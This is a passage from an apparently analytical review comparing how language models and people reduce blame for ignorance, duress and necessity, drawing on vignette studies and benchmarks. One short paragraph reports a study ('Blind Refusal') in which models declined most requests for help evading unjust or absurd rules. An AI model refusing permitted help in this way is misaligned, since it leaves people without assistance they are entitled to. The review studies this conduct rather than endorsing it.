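The last column shows the mitigation effect of ignorance that the patient couldn't easily have corrected. The mitigation gap is −2.50 for the habit, −2.58 for the kidney failure and −1.76 for fault, so the models gave this ignorance more weight than people did. The models' fault ratings also fell further as a share of the distance to the bottom of the scale, by 84% compared with 15% for people's. The scale may have limited the models' drop, since their last fault rating is very close to the minimum of 1.

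Nearly all of the 19 configurations reacted more strongly to the level of knowledge than people did on every question, so the average reflects a pattern they share. The level of knowledge explained 54% of the variation (η², a measure of effect size) in the models' ratings of responsibility for the kidney failure, and 15% in their answers on whether it would be unfair to decide on the basis of B's habit.

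Averaged over all three levels, the models rated B's fault at 2.90 and people rated it at 4.84, a difference of 1.16 standard deviations. Part of this difference arose because the models were already more lenient about fault when B knew the risk, and B's ignorance then lowered their ratings further. On responsibility for the habit, the models were harsher than people when B knew the risk and far more lenient when B did not.

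Nearly all of the gap between people's and the models' fault ratings comes from the case where the patient couldn't easily have found out. When the patient didn't know but could have looked it up, people's ratings were 0.41 lower than when he knew, and the models' were about 0.39 lower. Removing the easy access lowered people's ratings by another 0.20 and the models' by about 1.98. The models therefore faulted a patient who should have known almost as much as one who did know, and faulted him much less only when he had little chance of knowing.

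The models excused a patient who had been misled about as readily as one who had no easy access to information. Their ratings for the three misinformed patients were within about 0.2 points of those for the patient without easy access, and the source of the bad advice made a difference of only 0.1 to 0.3 points. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the models treat being misled as equivalent to never having known. However, the stories don't identify the adviser or explain why anyone would trust him. These details matter because a smoker who believed his doctor has a better excuse than one who believed a tobacco salesman. Chan's participants never read these versions, so these data don't show whether people would treat the misinformed patient in the same way.

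The models' decisions about the kidney moved in the same direction as their ratings. They chose A in 24.2% of cases when B knew the risk and in 7.5% when he had no easy access. They usually picked the random draw, and did so 82.6% of the time even when they held B responsible.

### How far to trust the gap

One weakness of this comparison is that each of Chan's participants read about only one level of knowledge, while the models read all six in one conversation, where the contrast is hard to miss. In Chan's other experiment, people, like the models, read both versions of every story, and the mitigating detail was that B had given up the habit after his diagnosis. This lowered people's ratings of his responsibility for missing out on the kidney by 0.79 points on a five-point scale, and the models' by 0.89. The gap between people and models almost disappeared when both read the stories side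 by side, though this experiment used a different detail and a different scale.

Hosseini and colleagues checked this by asking the models every question again in a separate conversation, and report that the models still assigned much less responsibility when B lacked the information. This is good evidence that the direction of the effect is real, but its size is less certain. The average rating in the knowledge stories hardly changed between the two formats (by −0.04 points), but an average over all levels would stay the same if the harsh ratings became milder and the mild ones harsher. Individual ratings differed between formats by an average of 0.56 points, nearly as large as the human effect of 0.61.

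In the original study, Chan and colleagues found that knowledge had a small but significant effect on people's judgments of fault, as did access to knowledge on their judgments of who should get the kidney. This contradicts Hosseini and colleagues, who write that the study found the human differences non-significant and conclude that people do not take access to knowledge into account.

The effect on participants' judgments is more likely to be small because of the kind of ignorance involved than because they missed the detail. One of the attention checks asked whether the patients knew about the risk, and the researchers dropped anyone who answered wrongly. B doesn't know that smoking can damage his *kidneys*, but nothing in the story suggests that he thinks smoking is harmless, and a reader may well assume that he had heard about lung cancer. He would then resemble the father who heard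 the news about the chocolate more than the one who had no warning. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't separate ignorance of a risk to the kidneys from ignorance of a risk to health in general. If people treat the excuse as partial and the models treat it as complete, the gap partly reflects different assumptions about what B knew.

Participants also blamed B more for missing the kidney if they thought people have more control over drinking, drugs and smoking. Each step up a five-point scale of control was associated with about half a point more fault, so participants at opposite ends of the scale differed by around two points, several times the effect of knowledge.

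B harmed only himself, and Chan and colleagues doubted whether the legal distinctions about knowledge apply to such a case. In Cushman's stories, where someone else gets burned, a person's beliefs affected blame more than anything else did. The flat human ratings for kidney patients are therefore a poor guide to how people treat ignorance in general. When only one patient can live, a participant might say that it is B's "own fault" simply because his habit damaged his kidneys and somebody has to lose. That judgment is more about who should bear the loss than about whether B acted wrongly. This would explain why knowledge mattered so little, and it suggests that the gap could be much smaller in a story about a careless driver or a poisoned child.

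The stories are also all medical. The models' ratings followed the same pattern when the scarce treatment was a lung cancer drug or a hip replacement, but Hosseini and colleagues had no human ratings for those versions. Their results show that the models' reaction to ignorance isn't limited to the kidney stories, but not whether the models differ from people outside those stories.

### Informed consent or a textbook rule

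Hosseini and colleagues attribute the models' ratings to informed consent, the principle in medical ethics that a patient must understand a risk before he can accept it. A smoker who could not have learned of the danger never accepted it, so he shouldn't be held responsible for it. They also describe the models' approach as more "textbook" than human reasoning. They treat these as one explanation, but either could be true without the other.

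In the literature on transplants, *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* describes the textbook view that drinkers are responsible for their liver disease if they can control their drinking and know that alcohol may cause the disease. Many writers extend the knowledge condition to people who *should* have known. A model trained on a lot of medical ethics could have learned this rule without giving any special weight to consent.

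The patient who could easily have looked up the risk helps to distinguish the two readings. He hasn't given informed consent, because he didn't know the risk. If the models' ratings depended mainly on consent, they should have fallen steeply for him. His fault ratings fell by only about 0.4 points, and the steep fall came when the information was no longer easy to get. A rule about what someone knew or should have known predicts this pattern, so the textbook reading fits the numbers better. A looser idea of consent, which requires only a fair chance to learn the risk, would fit them equally well.

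Neither reading explains the ratings for smoking itself. B knew that he was smoking, whatever he knew about kidneys, and people held him equally responsible for it at every level of knowledge. The models' ratings fell by two and a half points, which no standard theory of responsibility supports. Perhaps a model that judges B innocent of one thing also lowers its other ratings of him. The models gave their ratings in separate conversations and could not see their earlier answers, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but each prompt still included the sentence about B's ignorance.

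Hosseini and colleagues point out that good health information is unequally available, so this leniency towards ignorance, whatever its cause, will tend to favour patients from communities that lack it. One could call that fair, because it recognises a disadvantage, or unfair, because what a patient knew years ago has no bearing on how much he needs a kidney now. Hosseini and colleagues also worry about patients who follow bad advice from an AI. If another model later excuses those patients, the fault of the system that misled them may go unnoticed.

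### Accidents and negligence

The kidney result would be more convincing if a study of accidents had found the same thing. Two studies examine related questions, but neither can confirm or contradict the result.

The older study, *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), is of historical interest because it tested GPT-4 and earlier models. It collected 144 stories about causes from 20 cognitive science papers and 62 moral dilemmas from four more, and asked 25 people for a yes-or-no answer on each. Experts marked which factors each causal story contained, including whether the agent was aware or unaware. The researchers then calculated the difference in the average rate of "yes" between stories with one version of a factor and stories with the other. This difference resembles a mitigation effect, but the stories being compared also differ in other ways.

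Nie and colleagues found that models weighed the factors quite differently from people. Even GPT-4, which came closest, matched people's verdict (yes, no or divided) on only 43% of the causal stories. But the question was whether someone had caused the outcome, and a person can cause an accident without deserving any blame for it. The differences the researchers discuss for these stories also concern unusual events and broken rules more than awareness. This early study does not show whether models give ignorance more or less weight than people do.

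*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) asked models to read about cases of negligence (a drunk driver who injures someone, a workplace safety lapse, a medical error or a careless data breach) and rate how far they agreed with statements about blame and punishment. The researchers varied anger unrelated to the case, which makes people more punitive. Induced anger also tended to raise the models' ratings with reasoning mode on, but with it off the effect weakened, disappeared or reversed in some models. The careless person's knowledge stayed the same, so the study doesn't show whether models reduce blame for ignorance as much as people do. The result suggests that a study testing this should keep the story's emotional tone constant while changing what the agent knew.

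In real disputes, a listener has to decide whether a person who claims he did not know was mistaken or malicious. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) reports that a model can reach the same verdicts as people while attributing different motives to the people in the stories. If models are slower than people to suspect malice, they might accept a doubtful plea of ignorance more easily. Stories that state the ignorance as a fact would not reveal this difference.

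## Duress, orders and lack of control

In the artillery story, only the general can plead ignorance. The soldier who carries out the strike knows that workers are inside the building, so the only thing that might lower his blame is his platoon leader's order. Saying that he "had no choice" could mean that someone threatened him, that someone with authority over him gave an order, or that he had no means of preventing the injuries. A judge could give full weight to one of these excuses and very little to another.

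### Threats, orders and inability

Suppose the platoon leader points a pistol at the soldier and tells him to fire. This is duress. The soldier can still refuse, but he will probably die if he does. His excuse would be much weaker if the platoon leader threatened only to cancel his weekend leave.

In the original story, the soldier is under orders, but nobody threatens him with a pistol. He might be punished for refusing, and armies train soldiers to obey. Orders also often excuse a subordinate who doesn't know the harm he will cause, because he can reasonably assume that his superiors have checked the target. This soldier can't use that defence, since he knows about the workers. His remaining excuse is the pressure of authority, which is weaker than the threat of a pistol unless the punishment for disobedience is severe.

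The platoon leader was also under orders, but an order excuses only the actions it requires. The general let him choose between two buildings, so he could have obeyed without hurting anyone.

Now suppose that the gun fires by itself once the platoon leader has entered the target, and that the soldier can neither stop it nor warn anyone. Someone under a threat or an order could still prevent the harm by refusing and facing the consequences, but this soldier can't prevent it at all. He seems blameless unless he could have warned someone earlier.

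Yu and colleagues cover these cases with two of their five dimensions. Voluntariness is absent when coercion, authority or situational pressure seriously limits a person's choice, even without a threat. Controllability is absent when the person lacks the means, skill or opportunity to prevent the outcome. The researchers separate the two because knowing that someone acted under pressure doesn't settle what else they could have done. But the voluntariness label doesn't distinguish a soldier held at gunpoint from one who has only been given an order.

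The other three dimensions are intention, foreknowledge and obligation. Intention here means only that someone acted deliberately, whether or not they wanted the harm, so the obedient soldier acts intentionally. Foreknowledge means the person knew what would happen or should have foreseen it. Obligation means a duty to prevent the harm, so the soldier's duty to obey doesn't count.

### Stories with fixed roles

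Yu and colleagues wrote 11 story templates, each about a harmful event involving two or three people. In five, including a traffic accident and a drowning, nobody is responsible for anyone else's conduct. Three involve a parent or supervisor, and three involve a chain of command. The command stories include the artillery strike, a gunman who opens fire on his superior's order and injures a pedestrian, and an employee who causes an accident by following his boss's instructions.

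The researchers added rewritten Reddit posts about personal disputes. The final set has 7,639 questions about responsibility or blame in English and Chinese, each with the same four answer options, from "no" to "high". Of these, 4,776 come from the templates, including 747 from the command stories.

Each template varies some of the dimensions and fixes the others according to each person's role. Foreknowledge varies in all 11 templates, intention in eight and controllability in six, but voluntariness varies in none. The soldier, for example, acts under orders in every version. A researcher can compare him with the general, but the two men also differ in rank and in what they know, so the difference in their blame can't be attributed to orders alone. Researchers might be able to estimate how much lack of control reduces blame from the six templates in the public dataset that vary controllability.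 Yu and colleagues instead report how often models agree with human experts.

### Right order, wrong level

The researchers scored 32 models in two ways. Accuracy is the share of answers that exactly match the experts' label. Rank correlation, calculated only for the template stories, is 1 when a model ranks the people in a story in the same order as the experts do, and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

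xAI's Grok-4.3 did best on both. Averaged over responsibility and blame, it matched the experts' label 58.00% of the time, with a rank correlation of 0.627. On blame alone it reached 60.03% and 0.702, compared with 39.82% and 0.400 for the average model. Several of the commercial models were their developers' smaller ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini. Larger commercial models might have done better, since agreement rose with size among the 23 open models.

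Most models ranked people more accurately by blame than by responsibility, but they matched the exact level less often for blame. In an invented example, the experts assign "no" blame to the general, "low" to the soldier and "high" to the platoon leader. One model answers "no", "medium" and "high", and another answers "no", "low" and "medium". Both have the order exactly right, for a correlation of 1, and both match two of the three labels, so neither score distinguishes them. But the first model blames the soldier too much, perhaps because it gives his orders too little weight, while the second agrees with the experts about the soldier and blames the platoon leader too little.

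Yu and colleagues suggest that choosing a level of blame takes a finer judgment of severity and mitigating circumstances than ranking people does. This is plausible, but a model that is harsher overall could produce the same result even if it had no particular trouble with mitigating circumstances.

### Results for people who obeyed or had no control

An appendix to the study breaks accuracy down by story type and dimension. The table gives the blame results for five of the commercial models. The first column covers only the command stories, including judgments of the people who gave the orders. The other columns combine the templates and the Reddit posts.

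| Model | Command stories | Choice constrained | Acted freely | Couldn't prevent the harm | Could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 62.0% | 60.3% | 62.9% | 58.5% | 61.0% |
| Gemini-3.5-flash | 57.7% | 54.0% | 58.1% | 50.2% | 55.7% |
| Step-3.7-flash | 50.7% | 54.6% | 60.0% | 61.6% | 55.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 49.0% | 57.1% | 59.6% | 46.4% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 44.7% | 56.2% | 55.7% | 37.0% | 54.9% |

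These models agreed with the experts nearly as often about people whose choice was constrained as about people who acted freely. Some had more difficulty judging people who lacked control. GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 18 percentage points lower for people who couldn't have prevented the harm than for people who could, but Step-3.7-flash was more accurate for people who couldn't.

These figures don't show whether the wrong answers were too harsh or too lenient. A model could have the same accuracy whether it gives obedience too little weight or too much, so the study can't show that models discount orders, pressure or lack of control.

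Even a count of harsh and lenient errors could be misleading. When the experts' answer is "no", every wrong answer is too harsh, because "no" is the lowest answer on the scale. If the experts mostly answered "no" or "low" for people without control, as seems likely, a model that made mistakes at random would appear to give the excuse too little weight.

One comparison in the study does hint that models are too harsh on people under orders. Yu and colleagues wrote a simple rule that calculates a level of blame using only the labels for the five dimensions, cutting blame sharply when a person didn't act voluntarily or couldn't foresee the harm. On a sample of the blame questions about command stories, the rule matched the experts 50% of the time, a higher score than 29 of the 32 models achieved on the full set. But the rule had a large advantage because it was given the relevant facts, while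 the models had to find them in the text. Some of the models' errors may come from losing track of who knew what.

The same approach failed on responsibility. A version of the rule for that question matched the experts on only 17% of the command questions, while always giving the most common answer would have matched them about twice as often. The experts probably still held people responsible in cases where the rule excused them. Models also did worse on responsibility in these stories. Grok-4.3's rank correlation for responsibility was 0.665 in stories without a chain of command or supervision and 0.320 in command stories, while for blame it fell only from 0.757 to about 0.65. Experts and models seem to agree fairly well about which member of a chain of command deserves the most blame, but much less about who must answer for the outcome.

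### Two experts and their instructions

Two social psychologists provided the human answers for this comparison, each labelling every question independently. They agreed on 86.8% of the original 8,800 questions, and the researchers dropped the other 1,161. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining labels don't represent the wider population and may favour clearer cases.

The dropped questions matter more for this section's excuses than for the benchmark as a whole. By the paper's counts, the researchers dropped 16% of the questions about people whose choice was constrained, compared with 10% for people who acted freely. They also dropped 14% of the questions about command stories, compared with 9% for stories without supervisors or commanders. The experts disagreed most often in cases where it is unclear how much an excuse should count, and nobody knows how the models would have compared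 with people in those cases.

The experts also had written guidelines to consider excuses and mitigating circumstances. Under these guidelines, a responsible person may deserve less blame if he did not act voluntarily or lacked sufficient control. In the simplest version of the test, the models received only the story, the question and the possible answers. If the models turn out to blame obedient people more than the experts did, the guidelines could be part of the reason.

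A test of the mitigation gap for duress would need at least three versions of the same story, in which a soldier fires on a building on his own initiative, under an order, or with a pistol at his head. The story should also include how he feels about firing, since Woolfolk and colleagues found that people hold a coerced killer more responsible if he embraces the killing.

### The person or the situation

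Someone who explains conduct mainly by character will tend to give little weight to a threat or an order. Research on correspondence bias shows that people have this tendency, so models would differ from people only if theirs were stronger or weaker. Several studies examine whether models attribute behavior to the person or to the situation, but their stories don't involve people who were coerced into doing wrong.

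Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, gave three models short statements about success or failure, such as a student failing her programming class. The model chose among four explanations. For a failure, these were low effort, low ability, a difficult task and bad luck. The researchers used the probability p that the model gave each option to calculate

d = (p(effort) + p(ability)) − (p(difficulty) + p(luck))

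A positive d means the model puts more weight on the person, and a negative d means it puts more on the situation. If a model assigns 0.5 to effort, 0.2 to ability, 0.2 to difficulty and 0.1 to luck, d is 0.4.

The two larger models, Qwen-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, tended to attribute failure to the person, most often to effort. The smallest, Aya-Expanse-8B, tended to attribute it to the difficulty of the task and to luck. When a second person failed at the same task, all three models attributed failure to the person more often. This is odd, because if two people fail the same class, the class is more likely to be hard.

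The tendency to favour effort as an explanation may not carry over to duress. The statements gave no information about the situation, so the models had to guess. A model that guesses "low effort" might still give full weight to a threat at gunpoint if the story mentions one. Failing a class also isn't wrongdoing, and the study had no human participants for comparison.

The actor–observer asymmetry is the tendency to explain one's own failures by circumstances and other people's by character. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested for it in management scenarios as their measure of the fundamental attribution error. GPT-4o scored 0.18 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias, which is a mild bias in the human direction. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026) describes a similar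 discrepancy in how models explain failures when they take on roles such as executor and reviewer. A model judging a vignette is an observer, so this bias would work against the wrongdoer. People reading the same vignette are observers too, so the asymmetry alone doesn't predict that models and people will judge differently.

Extra context may change how models assign blame. *Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics* (2026) reports bias in how Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma attribute causes when they classify social media messages. Supplying the writer's goal and the context of the message reduced this bias. Classifying messages is very different from blaming someone, but the result is a reason to check whether a vignette describes the threat as fully as it describes the act.

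Evidence suggests that models are lenient about motives, as they are about doubtful pleas of ignorance. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compared how five models and two groups of people judged a doctor who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Most of the models ranked his character across these versions in broadly the same order as people did, but they judged his motives more kindly. On a six-point scale, they rated his wish to help others 1.13 points higher than people did on average, and his hostile motives 1.07 points lower. In four of the five models, hostile motives also counted less against his character than they did for people.

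If models read a coerced man as kindly as they read someone who exposes fraud, they may assume that the soldier hated what he was doing when the story doesn't mention his feelings. They would then blame him less than people who suspect that he didn't mind. This is only a guess, because exposing fraud is usually admirable and injuring workers isn't. Such a kind reading would work against the lean towards the person that Raj and colleagues found in larger models, and neither study shows which would matter more in a story about duress.

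### Which alternatives come to mind

Whether someone seems to have had no choice also depends on which options the judge thinks of. *Human vs. LLM-Generated Possibilities Shape Moral Judgments*, a 2025 conference abstract by Kirfel, Engelmann and Nussberger, reports that people blamed an agent more after considering options generated by a language model than after generating options themselves. People usually think of a few default options, while models produce broader and different sets. The researchers attribute the extra blame to the difference in kind between the two sets.

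A reader who thinks briefly about the soldier may see two options, to fire or to refuse and face punishment. A model might add that he could radio the general, report a fault with the gun, or aim to miss. The longer list makes "he had no choice" seem less convincing, even though his situation hasn't changed.

People made the judgments in this study and the model only supplied the options, so it doesn't show that models themselves blame coerced agents more. A model that lists options before it answers could plausibly reach a harsher verdict, though. The abstract gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the effect, so it is weak evidence on its own.

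The longer list may not lead to a better judgment. The soldier may really have had some of the options that a hasty reader overlooked, and if so he deserves some of the extra blame. Other options may occur only to someone with time to think. A soldier with a pistol at his head has a few seconds, and an option he couldn't have thought of in that time is a poor reason to blame him.

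## Necessity and hardship

Alternatives also matter when the pressure comes from need rather than a threat. Suppose Daniel has no money and steals bread and milk from a supermarket for his daughter, who hasn't eaten for two days. He could have fed her without stealing if a food bank round the corner was open, but if nowhere was open and nobody would help, stealing was the only way to feed her that night.

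### Why need justifies more than poverty does

In the second case, Daniel has a good claim of necessity. His daughter faces serious harm soon, the food will prevent it, he can't get any lawfully in time, and the supermarket will lose far less than she would. The claim weakens if any of these facts changes. The well-known story of Heinz, who could steal a medicine, states most of them from the start. As *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, the medicine is certain to save a life, Heinz has exhausted the lawful alternatives, and the druggist charges an extreme markup.

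Now suppose Daniel's daughter has had her dinner, and he steals the groceries because he is behind on the rent. He is still poor, but the theft no longer prevents a serious and immediate harm, and he could ask his landlord for more time. Poverty is also a weak basis for permitting theft because the permission would last as long as the poverty, rather than ending with an emergency, and would extend to everyone equally poor. Shopkeepers, some of them poor themselves, would bear the cost.

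Poverty can still reduce blame. Groceries take a much larger share of Daniel's money than of a rich man's, so his theft is weaker evidence that he doesn't care about other people's property. Months of worry about money may also make it harder for him to think clearly or resist temptation. Grief or illness can reduce blame in the same way. But he could have left the groceries on the shelf without anyone going hungry, so the theft is still wrong and he is partly to blame.

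Need and poverty often appear together, because poverty is usually why a parent can't buy food. A reader who is lenient toward a penniless father with a starving child may be responding to the child's hunger, the father's poverty, or both. A study has to separate the two to measure how much either affects the reader's judgment.

### When people accept an exception

People often accept rule-breaking when the need is serious. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) introduces MoralExceptQA, a set of 148 vignettes about three rules. Two are familiar rules against jumping a queue and interfering with someone else's property. The third, invented for the study, bans "cannonballing" into the pool at a summer camp. The table gives the share of people who thought it acceptable to break the rule in some of the vignettes.

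| Story | Accepted it |
|---|---|
| A diabetic who urgently needs sugar orders without queueing | 88% |
| A traveller whose flight leaves in three hours skips the queue | 5% |
| Hank paints over a mural by his neighbour's daughter, because a stranger will otherwise kill his son | 87% |
| Hank breaks all his neighbour's windows for $100 | 3% |
| A child cannonballs into the pool to escape a bee | 70% |

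The diabetic's case is one of necessity. Hank's choice about the mural combines necessity with duress, because a person makes the threat but someone other than Hank would die.

The models of the time did badly. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, matched the majority's verdict on 64% of the vignettes, compared with the 61% it would have scored by answering "no" every time. In 98.5% of its errors, it forbade something most people allowed. Jin and colleagues read its explanations and found that 79% cited the rule without mentioning the special facts of the story.

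They then had the model answer questions about the rule's purpose, and about who would gain or lose, before giving a verdict. The share of its errors that were too strict fell to 67%, and its F1 score, which accounts for both kinds of verdict, rose from 54 to 64. Its accuracy hardly changed, at 66%, so the questions mostly replaced strict mistakes with lenient ones.

These results come from older models, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on current ones. InstructGPT had particular trouble identifying a rule's purpose. Newer models probably do better at this, since their judgments matched people's in the later experiment about rules such as a restaurant's ban on dogs.

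Understanding an exception doesn't guarantee that a model will act on it. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested seven model families on requests for help in evading unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules. The models declined in 75% of their responses, even when they discussed why the rule had lost its force. The study measured willingness to help, and a model could refuse to help someone break a rule but still judge that person blameless for breaking it.

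### What moves a model towards breaking a rule

The largest body of evidence on anything close to necessity comes from Sauter and Schirmer's *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026). They began with 680 dilemmas that Scherrer and colleagues had written for *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023). Each dilemma offers two actions and sets one of the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten moral rules, such as "Do not kill" or "Do not break the law", against some benefit from breaking it. Sauter and Schirmer kept the dilemmas in which exactly one action broke the rule, had GPT-4o draft variants, and reviewed the drafts by hand, which left 302 dilemmas with up to three variants each.

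In one dilemma, a gang has kidnapped a group of hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The consequentialist variant adds that killing him could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. The emotional variant adds the hostages' terrified screams and pleas for help. The relational variant replaces the hostages with "your family". In every version, the model chooses between "I refuse to kill the leader" and "I kill the leader".

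The researchers put each version to 22 models 60 times, using three forms of the question, two orders of the answers and ten repetitions. This averages out much of the instability that Oh and Demberg found. The share of rule-breaking answers estimates the probability, P, that the model breaks the rule. The contextual preference shift, or CPS, is the change in that probability when the story gains a detail:

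CPS = P(breaks the rule, with the detail) − P(breaks the rule, plain story)

If a model chooses to kill the leader in 18 of 60 answers to the plain story and in 24 of 60 when the screams are added, then P, the share of answers in which it does so, rises from 0.3 to 0.4, a shift of 0.10. An average shift of 0.10 can mean a small change in every dilemma or a complete reversal in one out of ten. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 were decisive about the plain stories but often reversed their choice when the added detail was emotional or consequentialist.

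Nearly all the models moved towards breaking the rule, most of them by 0.05 to 0.15. Across the 22 models, the consequentialist details had the largest average effect, followed by the emotional and then the relational ones. For dilemmas about breaking the law, the kind closest to Daniel's theft, the average shifts were 0.105, 0.073 and 0.045.

The consequentialist variant resembles necessity most closely, because it spells out the harm that the act prevents. But it sometimes changes the stakes. Preventing "further crimes by the gang" is a new reason to kill the leader, and a sensible judge should give it some weight. The relational variant resembles a change from stealing for a stranger's child to stealing for one's own. The emotional variant describes the suffering of the people who need help. None of the three variants makes the person who breaks the rule poorer or more desperate, so the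 study provides little evidence about hardship.

It also has no neutral version with an irrelevant detail added, such as Daniel's van being parked under a lime tree. The consequentialist and emotional variants are on average 10 to 12 words longer than the plain stories, and Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they didn't test irrelevant additions. Length may account for part of the shift, but probably not all of it. The irrelevant anecdotes that Shaw and colleagues used made verdicts harsher in some tests and milder in others, while the consequentialist and emotional details pushed nearly every model in the same direction.

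### People and models compared

For comparison, 132 people answered 20 of the dilemmas, reading one version of each. They chose the rule-breaking act 57% of the time in the plain stories. Across the full set of dilemmas, however, the median probability of choosing that act was below one half for 19 of the 22 models.

The survey covered the rules against killing, depriving someone of freedom, breaking the law and neglecting a duty. Sauter and Schirmer don't report the models' average shifts on the 20 survey dilemmas, so the last column of the table is a simple average of the models' shifts for these four rules, each calculated over all the dilemmas about that rule.

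| Added detail | People's shift | 95% interval | Models' shift, same four rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 0.083 | 0.04 to 0.13 | 0.095 |
| Emotional | 0.105 | 0.04 to 0.18 | 0.074 |
| Relational | 0.122 | 0.05 to 0.19 | 0.058 |

People's judgments changed most when the beneficiary was someone close to them, while the models' judgments changed most when the story spelled out the benefit. Sauter and Schirmer attribute this to the difference between quick intuition and slower deliberation. They had told participants to go with their gut feeling, which may have favoured loyalty over calculation.

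Another possible explanation is that the change in wording is too small. The relational variant adds fewer than two words on average, and tests by Schröder and colleagues showed that some models barely respond to very small changes in a text. A model might give family ties full weight if the story included a sentence or two about them.

The human intervals overlap heavily, so another survey could easily put the three details in a different order. Each of the models' averages also falls inside the corresponding human interval. The figures are therefore only weak evidence that models give family ties less weight than people do, and no evidence that they give less weight to the benefits of breaking a rule.

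Sauter and Schirmer also compared people's and models' choices dilemma by dilemma. They classed each answer to the plain stories as for breaking the rule, against it or divided, and GPT-4o-mini agreed with people most often, on 65% of the stories. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, a small open model, agreed on only 35%, but the size of its shifts correlated more closely with people's for both consequentialist details (0.52, compared with 0.40 for GPT-4o-mini) and emotional details (0.61, compared with 0.50). GPT-4.1 agreed with people on half the plain stories, but its consequentialist shifts had a correlation of −0.12 with theirs.

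Agreement about the plain case is therefore a poor guide to agreement about the shift, but the survey is too small to show how poor. Each dilemma had four versions, so only about 33 people would have read each version. Chance would move the measured human shift in a single dilemma by around 0.12 in either direction, as much as the largest average effect. A correlation across 20 dilemmas has to reach about 0.45 to be clearly different from zero, and only six of the study's 66 correlations do.

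People and models differed greatly in some dilemmas. When the story included a military order to stand down while civilians were in danger, all three kinds of detail changed people's answers a great deal but models' answers very little. Sauter and Schirmer suspect that training to follow instructions makes models treat the order as binding. In a dilemma about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, people's answers changed moderately, but some models went from never banning him to always banning him. Models can therefore have an average similar to people's while responding too little in one story and too much in another.

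### Newer models

In tests run in November 2025, newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic followed rules more strictly than their predecessors, and their judgments shifted less when the story gave a reason to break the rules. GPT-5.1's judgments shifted by only 0.053 for the consequentialist detail, 0.037 for the emotional one and 0.047 for the relational one. The judgments of newer open models from Meta and DeepSeek shifted more than those of older ones. Reasoning mode was off, but the two models retested with it on gave broadly similar results.

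Stricter models weren't generally less responsive to the added detail. Sauter and Schirmer plotted each model's average probability of breaking the rule with the detail against its average without it. If strict and lenient models shifted by the same amount, the line through these points would have a slope of 1. The slopes were 1.07, 0.87 and 0.89, and none differed significantly from 1. With only 22 models, the intervals around the slopes are wide, but the result suggests that a model that rarely breaks rules can still respond to a reason for breaking one.

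### Choosing to steal and blaming the thief

In these dilemmas, the model has to say what it would do. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) includes a similar item, in which "you" could steal food for your starving family during an economic crisis and are asked how you would decide. Daniel's case is different because he has already taken the food, and the only question is how harshly to judge him.

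The difference between the contextual preference shift and the mitigation effect matters most for excuses. A justification should raise the chance of choosing an act as well as lower the blame for it, but an excuse lowers blame without giving anyone a reason to choose the act. Suppose a judge has a 10% chance of choosing to steal the groceries, whether or not he imagines being behind on the rent, but the unpaid rent lowers his rating of Daniel's blame from 6 to 4. His contextual preference shift is 0 and his mitigation effect is 2, so his choices alone would not show that hardship affects how he assigns blame.

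A model's choice may also depend on what its developers want an assistant to do. They have good reasons to discourage a model from choosing theft or killing, but those reasons don't affect how much criticism a desperate father deserves. A model could therefore be strict about its own conduct but forgiving of other people's. The refusals in *Blind Refusal* are consistent with this, though that study didn't ask the models to judge the rule-breakers.

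Some evidence suggests that the two kinds of answer at least move in the same direction. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asked models about reporting someone's crime, including what would be morally right, what a person would probably do, and what the model itself would decide. In all three cases, the models favoured reporting more as the crime became more serious and less as the offender became closer, from a stranger to a family member. The size of these effects varied between models. All three questions were about the act of reporting, so the study can't show how much the models would blame someone who stayed silent.

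Subtracting the models' shift from people's shift gives a rough counterpart of the mitigation gap for choices. In the table above, this difference is −0.01 for consequentialist details, 0.03 for emotional ones and 0.06 for relational ones. These are differences in probability, and no formula converts them into points of blame. They are relevant to necessity, which should affect both choices and blame, but even if they were zero, people and models could still differ greatly in how they treat poverty.

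### The parent who steals food

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, asked five models whether a theft much like Daniel's was permissible. The story has three versions: an unemployed parent whose children haven't eaten for two days, a working-class parent waiting for a delayed pay cheque, and a middle-class professional who simply doesn't pay.

DeepSeek-V3.1 judged the first two thefts permissible and the third not permissible. Madur prints only that model's answers, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-397B must have given the same three verdicts with reasoning mode off, because Madur lists every scenario on which the five models disagreed in that mode and no version of this story is on the list. The theft is also not among the four scenarios that Madur lists as losing their unanimity when reasoning mode was on.

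Madur uses the story to test whether verdicts change with the parent's economic position, and counts the change as demographic inconsistency. But changing the parent's economic position also changes their need. The professional can afford to pay, so they don't have to choose between theft and a hungry child. A careful judge with no class prejudice could easily give the same three verdicts.

Madur's benchmark contains ten such sets of three, and Claude and Gemini were each inconsistent on one. Since every model changed its verdict between the parents in this story, it must be that set. The only demographic inconsistency Madur recorded for these two models may therefore be a reasonable response to necessity.

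DeepSeek-V3.1's explanations are less consistent than its verdicts. For the unemployed parent, it prioritized the duty to care for the children. For the professional, it called theft a clear violation of property rights regardless of the thief's social situation, a principle that would also condemn the other two parents. A model's explanation doesn't necessarily show what produced its verdict, so the inconsistency is only weak evidence of confusion.

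To separate poverty from need, a study would have to vary them independently, as in these four versions of the theft.

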